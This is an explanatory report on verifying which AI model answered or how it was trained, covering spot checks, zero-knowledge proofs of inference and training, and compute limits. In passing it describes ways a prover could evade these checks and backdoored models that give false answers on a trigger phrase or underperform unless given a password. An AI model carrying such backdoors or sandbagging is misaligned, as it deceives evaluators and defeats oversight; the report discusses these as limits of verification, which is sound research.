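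This supports using the method against a provider that substitutes a cheaper model. A state could instead tamper with a few activations, and Anchuri and colleagues say that security against arbitrary cheating remains an open problem for language models. If the prover alters one activation in a layer of 4,096, a single path has a 1 in 4,096 chance of finding it. Raising that chance to 95 per cent would take about 12,000 paths. Each path also reveals the weights leading into one activation per layer, so after 12,000 paths the verifier would have seen about 95 per cent of the weights in that layer. As much would leak over 12,000 ordinary queries with one path each.

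### What the checker must hold

| Method | Largest model tested | What it detected | Main gap | What the checker needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Srivastava and colleagues | 117 million weights | Any departure that changes the weights | Choice of rounding | Data, code, seeds, rounding log and any starting weights |
| Arun and colleagues | 8 billion (RepOps) | Any false step | Needs one honest executor | Second party: the whole run; referee: usually one operation |
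| TOPLOC | 70 billion | Another model, changed prompt, lower precision | Text written by another model | Weights, prompt, answer and activation record |
| Token-DiFR | 30 billion | 4-bit quantisation, compressed working memory, wrong seed | Very small changes on mixed hardware | Weights, prompt, answer, seed and sampling code |
| Pal and colleagues | 8 billion | Another model, 8-bit quantisation, one step of fine-tuning | Skipped tokens | Table of expected logits |
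| Anchuri and colleagues | 7 billion | Another model, fine-tuned version | A few altered activations | Commitments, plus the weights on each path |

The methods that have the checker rerun a model all require its weights, so they are unsuitable for a rival's secret model. Pal and colleagues' routine check does not need the weights, but they assume that the model is public, and someone trustworthy must still run it to prepare the table. Anchuri and colleagues suggest proving in zero knowledge that the numbers on each path are correct, which would hide the weights and should take far less work than proving the entire computation. They have not built this version, and it would still miss most attempts to alter a single activation.

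## How does a zero-knowledge proof show which model gave an answer?

A zero-knowledge proof of inference covers every operation behind an answer instead of one random path, and the verifier never sees the weights. Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, a description of a similar proof system that is not itself zero-knowledge, writes the claim as

y = F(W, x, r)

The program F produces the reply y from the weights W, the prompt x and the random seed r. A public commitment fixes W in advance. Anyone with the commitment, the prompt, the reply and the proof can check at any later time that F produced y from W, without having the weights.

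### Committing to the weights

The prover publishes the commitment before it answers any questions. A plain Merkle tree would commit the prover to its weights, but a verifier who sampled the leaves would almost never find one altered weight among billions. The prover therefore first encodes the weights with an error-correcting code, which adds redundancy so that changing even one weight changes many entries in the encoded list.

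Sable uses a Reed–Solomon code. In the code's simplest form, the prover treats the weights as the coefficients of a polynomial and evaluates it at twice as many points as there are weights. With two weights, 3 and 2, the polynomial is 3 + 2X, and its values at 0, 1, 2 and 3 are 3, 5, 7 and 9. If the second weight becomes 4, the values become 3, 7, 11 and 15, so three of the four change. Changing one weight changes more than half of the values, however many weights there are.

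The prover builds its Merkle tree from these entries. If it later calculates with a different weight, it contradicts more than half of them. In the ideal case, the probability that 100 random checks all miss this is below 2^−100. The prover can also use the commitment to show that a particular calculation on the weights has a given result, without revealing the weights.

### Replacing floating-point numbers with integers

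The proof works with whole numbers modulo a prime p, so only the remainder after division by p counts. These numbers form a finite field, which supports addition, subtraction, multiplication and division but not rounding. The prover therefore has to quantise the model and express each rounding step as an equation.

Suppose it stores every number in units of 1/64. A weight of 0.30 becomes 19, and an activation of 1.52 becomes 97. Their product is 1,843, in units of 1/4,096. To return to units of 1/64, the prover divides by 64 and rounds to 29. It proves this by showing that

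1,843 + 32 = 64 × 29 + 19

where the 32 makes the division round to the nearest whole number and the last term is the remainder. The remainder must lie between 0 and 63. Without that condition, the prover could claim the answer was 28, with a "remainder" of 83.

The prime must also be large enough. 3 and 20 are the same modulo 17, so a prover could pass off one as the other. Sable's prime is about 2.1 billion, which keeps arithmetic fast because each number fits in 32 bits. But Solberg points out that a sum of 2^15 products of 8-bit numbers can reach 2^29, a quarter of that prime. Sable therefore attaches limits to every equation, so that an equation that holds modulo the prime also holds for the actual numbers.

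### Checking a sum with two random numbers

Most of a model's computation is matrix products, which are long lists of sums. The sumcheck protocol lets a prover convince a verifier of the total of a very long sum in a few short rounds.

For example, the polynomial g(x, y) = 2x + 3xy + 1 encodes the four numbers 1, 1, 3 and 6, because it equals 1 at (0, 0), 1 at (0, 1), 3 at (1, 0) and 6 at (1, 1). The prover claims that the four numbers add up to 11. All calculations are modulo 17.

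1. The prover adds up over both values of y but leaves x as a variable: g(X, 0) + g(X, 1) = 7X + 2. It sends this polynomial to the verifier.
2. The verifier sets X to 0 and to 1, gets 2 and 9, and confirms that they add up to 11. It then sends a random challenge, 5. Since 7 × 5 + 2 = 37, which is 3 modulo 17, the prover must now show that g(5, 0) + g(5, 1) = 3.
3. The prover sends g(5, Y) = 11 + 15Y.
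4. The verifier sets Y to 0 and to 1, gets 11 and 26, and confirms that their sum, 37, is 3 modulo 17. It picks a second challenge, 4, and calculates 11 + 15 × 4 = 71, which is also 3.
5. The verifier calculates g(5, 4) from the original formula. The result is 10 + 60 + 1 = 71, or 3 modulo 17. The values agree, so it accepts.

If the prover falsely claims that the sum is 12, it cannot send 7X + 2, whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 11. It sends 8X + 2 instead, whose values are 2 and 10. At the challenge 5, this false polynomial equals 42, or 8 modulo 17, while the true one equals 3. The prover must then defend a second false claim, that g(5, 0) + g(5, 1) = 8. It could send 11 + 3Y, whose values at 0 and 1 are 11 and 14, which add up to 25, or 8 modulo 17. At the challenge 4, this polynomial equals 23, or 6 modulo 17. The verifier calculates that g(5, 4) is 3, not 6, and rejects the claim.

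Two different straight lines meet at no more than one point, so the prover escapes detection only if a challenge lands on the point where its false line crosses the true one. The probability of this is 1 in 17 in each round and 33 in 289, or about 11 per cent, over two rounds.

Real systems use far larger fields to make this chance negligible. A sum of 2^40 products takes only 40 rounds. Each round uses a quadratic polynomial, and a false one can agree with the true one at no more than two points, so a cheating prover's chance of going undetected is at most 80/p. With Sable's prime, this is about 1 in 27 million. A prover could retry in private until it succeeded, so Sable draws these challenges from an extended field with about 2^124 elements.

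### From sums to matrix products

Each entry of a matrix product C = A × B is a sum:

C(i, j) = A(i, 1) × B(1, j) + A(i, 2) × B(2, j) + …

The prover and verifier encode each matrix as a polynomial, just as g encodes four numbers. The verifier picks one random point for the row and column, and the prover uses sumcheck to show that the equation holds there. If any entry of C is wrong, the equation fails at almost every point, so the verifier doesn't need to check every entry, which would mean repeating the multiplication.

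In the toy example, the verifier calculated the last value itself because it knew g. Here it needs one value from the polynomial for the activations and one from the polynomial for the weights. The prover obtains the value for the weights from the commitment and proves that it is correct. The value for the activations becomes the next claim to prove, so the proof runs backwards through the layers to the prompt. According to *Anthropic 开源 FlashProve 系统* (杨, 2026), a proof for one request in Anthropic's FlashProve system involves about 2,000 sumchecks.

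Sumcheck alone leaks information about the numbers being summed. When the prover sends the polynomial 7X + 2, the verifier learns that the first two numbers add up to 2 and the last two to 9. A zero-knowledge system masks such messages with random values that cancel out in the checks.

### Tables for everything else

Models also contain functions that are hard to express as additions and multiplications, such as softmax, which turns scores into proportions that add up to 1. For these, the two sides agree on a table of inputs and correct outputs, and the prover shows that every input-output pair it used is in the table.

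Let the numbers 3, 4 and 5 stand for the three pairs in a small table, and suppose that the prover looked up 3, 5 and 3. It declares how often it used each entry: twice, never and once. The verifier then picks a random α, and the prover shows that

1/(α − 3) + 1/(α − 5) + 1/(α − 3) = 2/(α − 3) + 0/(α − 4) + 1/(α − 5)

If the prover had used 6, which is not in the table, the left side would contain 1/(α − 6), and no declared counts would balance the equation except at a few values of α. Since both sides are long sums, sumcheck can verify them too. The same method checks that a remainder lies between 0 and 63.

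A small field can let a prover cheat this check. Modulo 17, for example, 17 copies of any fraction add up to 0, so a prover that used the false entry exactly 17 times would pass. Solberg counts about 7 × 10^11 lookups for 16,384 tokens of text in a model with 32 billion weights, which is hundreds of times Sable's prime. To prevent this kind of cheating, Sable splits the lookups into groups of at most 2^30 and checks each group's counts separately.

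### Replacing the verifier's challenges with hashes

So far the verifier has had to answer every message with a random challenge. A recording of that exchange would convince nobody else, because the two sides could have agreed on the challenges beforehand. The Fiat–Shamir method replaces each challenge with a hash of everything the prover has sent up to that point. In the example, the first challenge would come from the hash of the commitment, the claimed sum and the polynomial 7X + 2, so the prover cannot know the challenge until it has fixed the polynomial.

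The prover can retry until it gets a favorable hash, as it can with a sample computed from the root of a Merkle tree. This would take about nine attempts on average in a field of 17 elements, but no practical number of attempts would be enough in a field of 2^124 elements.

### From zkLLM to a model with 70 billion weights

The zkLLM system of 2024 brought these methods to large language models. Solberg says it combines sumcheck, table lookups and a special protocol for attention (the part of a model that relates each token to earlier ones), and credits it with proofs for models of up to 13 billion weights. But *DeepProve* (Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues, 2026) describes zkLLM as limited to particular components such as softmax. The paper also says that zkGPT, from 2025, was a partial implementation and covered only one token.

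DeepProve, by Gailly and colleagues, covers every token of a reply from the small models GPT-2 and Gemma 3. It starts from the finished text and proves that each token was the right choice given the ones before it, because proving the generation process one token at a time would make the proof very large.

Lim and Yong (2026), in *Seal, Then Sample*, scaled to Llama-2-70B by proving only part of the computation. They divide the model into 163 chunks. The prover commits to the numbers that pass between chunks, then proves the first and last chunks, which link the computation to the prompt and the answer, and three others chosen at random. A single false chunk among the other 161 has a 3 in 161 (1.9 per cent) chance of being selected. Detecting the same fault with 95 per cent probability would take 160 independent audits.

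Lim and Yong acknowledge that their scheme has no equivalent of the error-correcting code for weights, so nothing spreads one false chunk across the rest of the record. They also don't claim that their prototype is zero-knowledge. It lets such proofs handle larger models, but for a treaty it has the same weakness as random re-execution.

### What FlashProve and Sable prove

On 2 November 2026 Anthropic released FlashProve, which it built with researchers at EPFL, MIT and the company StarkWare. The team tested it on Llama 4 Maverick, an open model from Meta with about 400 billion weights. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) suggests that such proofs could help verify compliance with rules on the pace of AI development.

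Maverick is a mixture-of-experts model. In each mixture-of-experts layer, a component called the router sends each token to one of 128 specialised parts, called experts, so a token uses only about 17 billion of the model's weights. FlashProve proves that the router chose correctly and that the chosen experts' computations were done correctly, without revealing which experts the router chose.

Sable followed the same month. Solberg, who built it, compares the two systems in detail:

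| | FlashProve | Sable |
|---|---|---|
| Largest model tested | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion weights | Qwen2.5-32B and Qwen3-32B, about 32 billion weights |
| Tokens checked | One by default; optionally every token of a stored reply | Every token of the reply |
| Rule for choosing a token | Highest score by default; a looser rule for whole replies | Highest score, or sampling with a fixed seed |
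| Where the reply ends | Not checked | Checked |
| Longest text, including the prompt | 1,024 tokens | 16,384 tokens |
| Weights hidden | Yes | No |
| Proved in Lean | Completeness, soundness and zero knowledge of the protocol | Nothing |

By default, a FlashProve proof shows only that the committed model gives its highest score to the one token that follows the prompt. Most chat services sample at random from the likely tokens, so they do not always choose that one. With the optional setting, a reply written by a different model would still pass if every token met the looser rule. A provider could also cut off a reply before an inconvenient sentence, and the shortened reply would still pass.

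Sable closes these gaps. The user supplies a random number that helps determine the seed, so the provider cannot keep sampling until it gets a reply it prefers. A long reply written by a forbidden model is very unlikely to pass, because the approved model would have to produce exactly the same tokens with that seed. Checking activations alone, as TOPLOC does, would miss this substitution.

But Sable's proofs disclose some values from the computation. Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs would leak a closed model's weights, so Sable is currently suitable only for open models. Of the two systems, a state could use only FlashProve for a secret model. 孙 (2026) reports in *17秒验明AI“真身”！Anthropic开源可证明推理系统，能抓模型调包* that FlashProve still does not hide the model's architecture. The verifier also needs the prompt and the reply, so a rival government acting as verifier would have to read users'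 conversations.

Each FlashProve commitment also supports at most 688,127 batches of proofs, or about 16.5 million requests at 24 per batch. If two million requests were checked each day, the prover would need a new commitment every eight days, and the verifier would have to confirm each time that the weights had not changed.

### What the Lean proofs cover

Lean is a program that checks mathematical proofs step by step. The FlashProve team used it to prove the protocol's completeness, soundness and zero knowledge, and to write a slow reference verifier. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, explains that Lean guarantees that this verifier accepts only statements covered by the soundness theorem. The faster C++ verifier for everyday use has no such guarantee, but the two verifiers agreed on every test proof.

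Nobody has formally verified the program that generates the proofs. The team does not promise that the paper, the protocol in Lean and the running code all match, so people still have to compare them by hand.

This division favours the verifier. A fault in the prover's program cannot make the reference verifier accept a false statement, but it could make the program leave out some of the random masking and so reveal information about the weights, even though the protocol as designed is zero-knowledge. A state with a secret model would need to audit that program carefully before sending its first proof to a rival.

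### How far the integer model departs from the original

A proof covers the integer version of a model, which does not always choose the same token as the original. Lim and Yong's first integer version of TinyLlama, a small language model, produced nonsense because it stored the numbers passed between layers in 12 bits. Using about 24 bits restored sensible output.

Researchers often measure the remaining difference between the two versions on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles. At each position in the text, they check whether both versions give the highest score to the same next token.

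| System | Positions where the top token matches |
|---|---|
| Lim and Yong | 84.8 to 84.9 per cent |
| Sable, on Qwen2.5-32B | 86.3 per cent |
| FlashProve, on Llama 4 Maverick | 93.2 and 90.6 per cent, on two sets of text |

These figures show that the two versions would soon write different texts. If mismatches were independent, versions that agreed on 86.3 per cent of tokens would match for ten tokens in a row only 23 per cent of the time. Because the figures come from different models, they do not show which method is more accurate.

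Text that differs from the original model's is not necessarily worse. Sable's integer versions of two Qwen3 models scored within 1.6 percentage points of the originals on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and within 1.7 points on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Solberg reports no loss of ability comparable to the mismatch in tokens. FlashProve's developers did not run such tests.

The difference matters more for a treaty than for most users. If a state serves the original model but generates proofs from the integer version, it often won't be able to prove an honest reply. A dishonest state could then blame a missing proof on rounding. The simplest solution is for the state to serve the integer version and for inspectors to test it, as Sable requires. The state then has to accept a slightly less accurate model and run software that few providers use today.

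Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, adds another objection to integer substitutes. Whether the provider can produce a proof depends on activations that should stay secret, so each failure reveals a little about them. Song instead keeps the floating-point model unchanged. The provider commits to a record of the computation, and the proof covers random samples of it, allowing a stated amount of rounding error in each operation.

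The default version takes three sets of 105 samples. If half of the computation is false, the chance that all 105 samples in a set miss it is 2^−105, so even a prover that retries 2^64 times has a chance of only about 2^−41. This guarantee applies only when at least half is false, so a provider could falsify just under half of the computation, or replace just under half of the tokens, in every reply and still be accepted. Song allows this because the system targets companies that switch to a cheaper model to save money. A state that had a forbidden model write one paragraph of a long answer would stay well under the limit. Lowering the limit to 10 per cent raises the total from 315 samples to 2,073, and Song has so far produced a proof with the default 315 for a model with only 0.6 billion weights.

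### What a valid proof leaves open

A commitment identifies a particular set of weights, "not a marketing name", as Lim and Yong put it. If inspectors examine one model and the prover commits to another, every later proof will be valid but useless, because it will concern the wrong model. For an open model, anyone can recompute Sable's commitment from the published weights. For a secret model, the inspectors could require a proof with each answer during their tests and then insist on the same commitment in deployment. One use Anthropic has in mind, according to *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* (Constantin, 2026), is to let evaluators confirm in this way that they are testing the model the provider actually serves.

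The proof also doesn't show that an answer is true or safe. If a developer has trained a model to give false information when a prompt contains a certain phrase, the false answer will still have a valid proof, because the committed weights produced it. Users may also receive a harmful answer before anyone checks it. FlashProve sends the reply first and generates the proof afterwards, because proving takes 70 to 95 times as much GPU time as running the model.

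Anthropic also proposes using proofs to document failed attempts. Before releasing a piece of software, a company could prove that a given model had used a million tokens to search it for flaws and found none. The proof would establish that this attempt took place, but the company could still leave out a second attempt that did find a flaw.

The same limit applies to a whole data centre. Anthropic suggests that regulators could demand proofs of all the inference a company declares for a given period, as evidence that its chips were serving users instead of training a stronger model. But 孙 notes that such proofs cannot rule out that training took place at the same time. Song adds that such a proof shows that the provider has a valid record of the computation, but not which chip carried it out. A state could generate the records on undeclared chips and use the declared ones to train a forbidden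 model.

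## Can zero-knowledge proofs cover training?

A proof of inference starts from weights that the prover has already committed to, and it gives no information about how the prover obtained them. To cover training, the statement has to begin with the starting weights, W₀, and follow every change:

W₁ = T(W₀, B₁), W₂ = T(W₁, B₂), and so on up to the finished model

Here T is one training step, and B₁ and B₂ are batches of data. The prover has to show that it computed every step correctly, that every batch came from the committed dataset, and that every step started from the weights the previous one produced.

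Each training step has three parts. The forward pass is the same computation as inference. The backward pass calculates the gradient, and it needs two matrix products for every one in the forward pass, one for the gradient with respect to the layer's inputs and one for the gradient with respect to its weights. The optimiser then turns the gradient into a change to the weights. With AdamW, a common optimiser, the prover must also prove the updates to two running averages for each weight, as well as square roots and divisions.

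Take the earlier model with a single weight of 1, trained on the data point x = 1, y = 3 with a step size of 0.1. The three parts give three equations:

prediction: 1 × 1 = 1

gradient: (1 − 3) × 1 = −2

new weight: 1 − 0.1 × (−2) = 1.2

If each batch holds 10 million tokens, the model with 10^12 weights needs about 6 × 10^19 operations per step and 1.5 million steps to process its data.

Rounding is also a bigger problem in training than in inference. If a weight is stored in units of 1/64, a change of 0.001 rounds to zero. Training therefore needs finer units, which increase the computation needed for the proof.

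The prover links the steps by committing to the weights after each one and using that commitment as the starting point of the next. It can also combine two proofs into one by proving that it has checked both, and repeat this until a single short proof covers the whole run.

### From image classifiers to fine-tuning

The first such systems for deep networks dealt with image classifiers. zkDL proved the forward and backward passes of networks with tens of millions of weights. Kaizen proved complete training steps and combined the proofs into one short proof. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that Kaizen needed 882 seconds per step for a network with 10.1 million weights. At that speed, proving a 78,000-step run, like those in the proof-of-learning experiments, would take more than two years.

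Proving training became feasible for language models when researchers turned to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that freezes the original weights and trains small additions to them. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, LoRA might train two smaller matrices, one 4,096 by 8 and the other 8 by 4,096, which together have 65,536 weights instead of 16.8 million. The proof still has to cover the computation that uses the frozen weights, but not any updates to them.

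In *zkLoRA*, Liao, Wang and colleagues (2025) presented a system, now called VeriLoRA, that proves the forward pass, backward pass and update while hiding the weights and the data. They tested it on six models with 3 to 13 billion weights, using one training example per step. Checking a proof took less than 4 seconds, but producing one for the slowest model took 249 seconds. At that rate, proving training on 10,000 examples would take 29 days on one chip, not counting the time to compute commitments.

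*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) went further towards covering a whole run. Its system, VFT, combines 10,000 step proofs into one in about nine minutes on four chips. It can also enforce quotas, for example that no more than 5 per cent of the examples in each epoch have a "medical" tag. But the proof only counts tags, so a paper on enhancing viruses would go unnoticed if the prover tagged it "general". VFT also starts from a public model and publishes the finished weights, so it is unsuitable for a state with a secret model.

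| System | Largest model | What the proof covers | Proving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaizen | 10.1 million weights | A full training step | About 15 minutes per step |
| VeriLoRA | 13 billion | A LoRA step on one example | 2 to 4 minutes per step, plus 3 to 9 minutes for commitments |
| VFT | Not reported | LoRA steps, combined into one proof | 17 to 31 seconds per step |
| VeriDP | 11.2 million | Privacy protection during training | 0.3 to 8.5 seconds per example |

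The entry "not reported" comes from a survey by Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*. VFT's times cannot be compared with VeriLoRA's without the model's size.

A proof of fine-tuning could support the claim that a developer carried out agreed safety training. The two states would agree on the dataset, and the prover would show that its committed model had been fine-tuned on it. As with a tested model, the verifier would then have to insist that the deployed model match the same commitment. These steps would not reveal how the prover trained the original model.

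VeriDP proves a narrower claim, that training was differentially private. Such training shortens any example's gradient that exceeds a set length and adds random noise, so that no single example has much effect on the weights. An earlier system, Confidential-DPproof, was the first to prove differentially private training in zero knowledge, according to *Zero-Knowledge Proof-based Verifiable Decentralized Machine Learning in Communication Network* (2023). Confidential-DPproof took about 100 hours on the CIFAR-10 images, and Liang and colleagues note that the verifier had to stay online throughout.

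Such a claim requires evidence about the training process. *Efficient Public Verification of Private ML via Regularization* (2025) proves that nobody can establish it by examining the released model alone. The paper describes a training program that puts an undetectable back door in the model. The model works normally until someone triggers the back door, and then it outputs the training data.

### Proving a property of the finished model

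Other claims concern only what a finished model does, so the prover can leave out how it was trained. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) takes this approach. Its software converts a model in a standard file format into a form that can produce proofs of the model's test results. The largest model the software handled had about 250,000 weights, according to *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, June 2026).

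In October 2026 Liang and colleagues adapted the idea to language models. The order of events is the most important part of their protocol:

1. The verifier chooses a measure, such as the model's average prediction error on a text, and the range of values it will accept.
2. The prover fixes the program that calculates this measure and commits to the model's weights.
3. Only then does the verifier choose the test texts and send them to the prover.
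4. The prover runs the model on them and proves, with sumchecks and table lookups, that the committed weights give the stated value.
5. The verifier checks the proof and whether the value lies in the accepted range.

The prover cannot train the model on texts it has not seen, but it sees them in step 3, so the verifier needs new texts for every new model. The order of the steps also doesn't stop the prover from preparing for a topic it knows in advance. A state that expects questions about weapons could train its model to answer them badly unless the prompt contains a password, then commit to that model.

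Liang and colleagues report proving times of 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. The verifier needs less than half a second. These figures are estimates rather than timings of complete proofs about trained models. They timed the main operations separately on arrays of made-up numbers with the right dimensions, estimated some times from measurements at other sizes, and added them up according to how often each model uses each operation. Each total covers a single text of 512 tokens, so proving the results of a test with 1,000 such texts would take about 36 hours for the largest model.

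Liang and colleagues compare these times favourably with Kaizen's 882 seconds, but Kaizen proves a training step and zkLLMPoT proves only a forward pass. They state that their protocol does not cover the backward pass. Although "PoT" stands for "proof of training", zkLLMPoT would accept any weights that produce the right value, so it can't show whether the prover used 10^25 or 10^27 operations, trained on forbidden data or stole the model. It can test whether a model predicts a particular document suspiciously well, which suggests that the document was in the training data, but an ordinary result doesn't show that the document was absent.

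The protocol also requires both sides to know the model's architecture, and therefore its number of weights. This information may still mislead the verifier. Xia and colleagues cite an attack in which a provider keeps a large architecture but chooses weights that make it do only the computation of a much smaller model, and the proofs remain valid.

### A proposal for complete training runs

To avoid handing checkpoints to the verifier, Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose that the prover rerun parts of the training itself and prove the result in zero knowledge:

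1. Before training, the prover publishes a hash that commits it to the dataset, the starting weights and a private specification of the training step. The specification lists every operation, the precision of the numbers and the order of additions.
2. During each step, the chips compute the Merkle roots of six sets of numbers per layer, and the prover publishes these roots in a hash chain.
3. A device on the cables between servers makes its own hashes of the traffic. Without this outside observation, the prover could publish a consistent record of a run that never took place.
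4. Once the record is fixed, the verifier reveals a random seed that it committed to before training. The seed determines which steps, layers and numbers the prover has to account for.
5. The prover reruns those steps and feeds the results into a zero-knowledge virtual machine, a system that proves that a program ran correctly without revealing its private inputs. The program checks the results against the published roots and recalculates the selected numbers.

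Earlier systems prove an integer version of the computation, whereas this one would prove the arithmetic that the chips carried out in BF16, a 16-bit floating-point format. The proof splits each number into a sign, an exponent and a fraction, which it can treat as integers. To multiply 1.5 × 2^3 by 1.25 × 2^−1, for instance, it multiplies the fractions and adds the exponents to get 1.875 × 2^2, then checks that the chip rounded correctly. The prover must train deterministically, so that a rerun reproduces every committed number.

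Sumcheck does not work on this arithmetic, because the result depends on the order in which the chip adds and rounds. The verifier therefore picks 4,605 entries at random from each matrix product it checks. If at least 1 per cent of a product's entries are wrong, the chance that the sample misses them all is below 10^−20.

The system would produce three types of proof:

- A *genesis proof* covers one complete step from the committed starting weights, on examples that the verifier picks at random from the dataset. It shows that the specification describes a program the prover can actually run.
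- *Step proofs* cover randomly chosen parts of the run.
- *Ex-ante attestations* enforce limits that the prover accepted before training. These can concern the number of operations, the procedure (such as a ban on reinforcement learning) or the data.

To prove compliance with a limit on training data, the prover would run a public classifier on a sample of documents and prove in zero knowledge that it flags no more than an agreed share. A verifier who would otherwise have to read 300 of the prover's files could then check them without seeing any.

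Storage limits how far back in training the verifier can check. Saving the weights of a model with 405 billion parameters at every step takes 81 terabytes for only 100 steps. The verifier would have to issue its challenges before the prover deletes the relevant data, or the prover would have to recreate old steps exactly from saved checkpoints.

### Enforcing a limit on computation

To enforce the ceiling of 10^26 operations, each step proof would update a counter:

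total after this step = total after the previous step + operations in this step

and show that the new total is no higher than 10^26. With 6 × 10^19 operations per step, the opening example would end at 9 × 10^25 after 1.5 million steps. The prover could continue to step 1,666,666, but it could not produce a valid proof for the next one.

The counter uses the number of operations in the specification, so the verifier also needs a way to detect computation that the specification leaves out. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues consider four ways to exceed the limit:

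| What the prover does | What exposes it |
|---|---|
| Uses wider layers than declared | The weights do not fit the declared Merkle tree |
| Uses more layers than declared | The gradients and the volume of network traffic do not match |
| Trains on more data than declared | Some batches contain examples missing from the committed dataset |
| Runs more steps than declared | The device on the network counts more rounds of traffic than there are declared steps |

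If the prover uses α times as much data as it declared, Q random checks detect the excess with probability 1 − α^−Q. Seven checks are enough to detect doubled data with 99 per cent probability, and 49 are enough to detect a 10 per cent excess with the same probability.

A more serious gap is that the basic protocol does not prove that the starting weights were random. The prover commits to them, but they could come from a hidden training run that the counter never included. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues leave proof of the weights' origin to a later version. Choi and colleagues derive the starting weights from the dataset by a public formula, which might fill this gap if the prover could prove that calculation in zero knowledge.

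One false step is enough to swap in secret weights later, and Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues accept that random checks will usually miss a single well-chosen false step. But if 1 per cent of all steps are false, 1,000 random checks have only about a 1 in 23,000 chance of missing them all.

The proposal also makes the counter public, so a verifier that knows the batch size could work out the number of weights from how much the counter rises at each step. The prover could avoid this by publishing only a commitment to the counter and proving that the hidden total is below the limit.

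### Whether it can be built

The proposal covers only the pretraining of dense models, which use all their weights for every token. Four common features of large training runs are outside its scope:

- *Mixture-of-experts models.* The router decides during the run which weights to use, so the prover would also have to commit to those decisions and prove them.
- *Reinforcement learning.* The prover cannot commit in advance to data that the model generates during training, so it would have to commit to the random seeds and prove that the model really produced that data.
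- *Training across several data centres.* Different parties may control the connections, and the verifier would need consistent records from all of them.
- *Traffic inside a server.* The device on the cables between servers cannot see data that chips in the same server exchange.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues say these could be added without a redesign, and they acknowledge that mixture-of-experts models and reinforcement learning are increasingly important to the most capable systems. Until reinforcement learning is covered, a state could comply with every check on pretraining and then do a large amount of it undeclared.

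Most of the performance figures are estimates. The team measured the overhead of deterministic training on eight chips for a model with 7 billion weights, then applied the result to a model with 405 billion. Nobody has yet produced a zero-knowledge proof of a backward pass in floating-point arithmetic for a model with even a million weights. The team calls producing such a proof its riskiest milestone, because a fundamental obstacle would force them to redesign the protocol.

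Hardware faults are another difficulty. The team expects roughly 100 to 1,000 undetected errors in a run of this size, and nobody can yet reliably distinguish them from tampering that a prover has disguised as faults.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues nevertheless estimate that a deployable prototype is possible within about 36 months, or by mid-2029. Earlier assessments were much more pessimistic. In 2023, Shavit wrote that such methods could not efficiently handle long sequences of updates to models with billions of weights. In 2025, Baker and colleagues cited an estimate that proofs would make training about 500,000 times as expensive, and warned that the proofs would reveal the model's architecture.

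These judgements conflict less than they appear to because they concern different tasks. Shavit and Baker et al. assessed proofs of the entire computation, whereas the new proposal proves small random samples of it. The proposal's own figures support the pessimistic view of proving the entire computation. Proving one step of the 405-billion-weight model would take about seven hours on 1,024 chips, even with sampling inside each matrix product. At that rate, proving a full 100,000-step run would take 80 years.

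Under the proposal, a spot check could plausibly keep the weights secret, which is not possible with re-execution alone. Xia and colleagues cite the paper under a more cautious title, *Proposals and challenges for zero-knowledge verification of frontier AI training*. The 36-month estimate depends on progress on 13 open problems, including the proof of the backward pass. A trial on a model with a million weights would test that proof long before anyone had to install equipment in a data centre.

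## What would verification cost at the scale of the largest models?

The simplest way to compare verification techniques is by their overhead, the extra computation divided by the computation it checks. Repeating a whole training run has an overhead of 100 per cent. The overheads of the other techniques range from a few per cent to hundreds of thousands of times the original computation.

| Technique | What it establishes | Model and hardware | Overhead |
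|---|---|---|---|
| Deterministic training | Nothing alone, but it allows exact reruns | 7 billion weights, eight H100 chips | 1.6 to 8.2 per cent |
| Recorded fine-tuning, with samples rerun in a secure enclave | The sampled parts are genuine | Several models, one with 14 billion weights | 11 to 36 per cent |
| Full re-execution | Every step is genuine | Any | 100 per cent |
| Sable | A known model wrote the whole reply | 32 billion weights, one RTX PRO 6000 chip | 41 to 50 times |
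| FlashProve | A hidden model chose the next token | 400 billion weights, 17 billion active per token, one H100 | 72 times overall, 94 under the heaviest load |
| VeriLoRA | One LoRA fine-tuning step is correct | 3 to 13 billion weights, one A100 chip | About 1,000 times |
| Proof of all training | Every step is correct | Estimate only | 500,000 times |

The last figure is the 2025 estimate that Baker and colleagues cite. The enclave figure comes from a system, cited by Xia and colleagues, that commits to the numbers passed between blocks of the model during fine-tuning, then reruns randomly chosen blocks in an enclave. Most of the computation happens outside the enclave, so the figure does not apply to training entirely inside one.

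Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues measured the overhead of determinism as 1.6 per cent for texts of 2,048 tokens, 3.9 per cent for 4,096 and 8.2 per cent for 8,192. Most of it comes from the backward pass through attention, so the overhead would probably be higher when training on longer texts.

### Why the ratios are not strictly comparable

Each ratio depends on the software used as the baseline. Solberg compares Sable's 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens with the 1.86 seconds that Sable's own integer software takes to run the model, a ratio of about 50. Against SGLang, a widely used and faster program, the ratio is about 90. FlashProve's figures, which Pogorelec reports, already use a fast program like SGLang as the baseline. On that basis, the two systems have similar overheads.

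The length of the reply also affects the ratio. In Solberg's test, only 16 of the 4,096 tokens were generated text. Generating text is much slower than reading a prompt, and took about 0.037 seconds per token in this test. If half of the tokens had been generated, running the model would have taken about 77 seconds and the proof about as long as before, so the ratio would have been only 1.2. That figure would make proving look more efficient than it would be on a commercial server, because a chip that writes one reply at a time is mostly idle, while commercial servers handle many requests together.

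Some published ratios also fail a simple check. Xia and colleagues timed VeriLoRA at 253 seconds for a step on 2,048 tokens with a 7-billion-weight model, and reported that this was 11,100 times as long as ordinary training. An ordinary step would then take 0.023 seconds. But an ordinary step needs about 5.7 × 10^13 operations, and an A100 can perform at most about 3.1 × 10^14 a second, so the step must take at least 0.18 seconds. The true ratio is therefore no higher than about 1,400, which is consistent with the developers' own figure of about 1,000.

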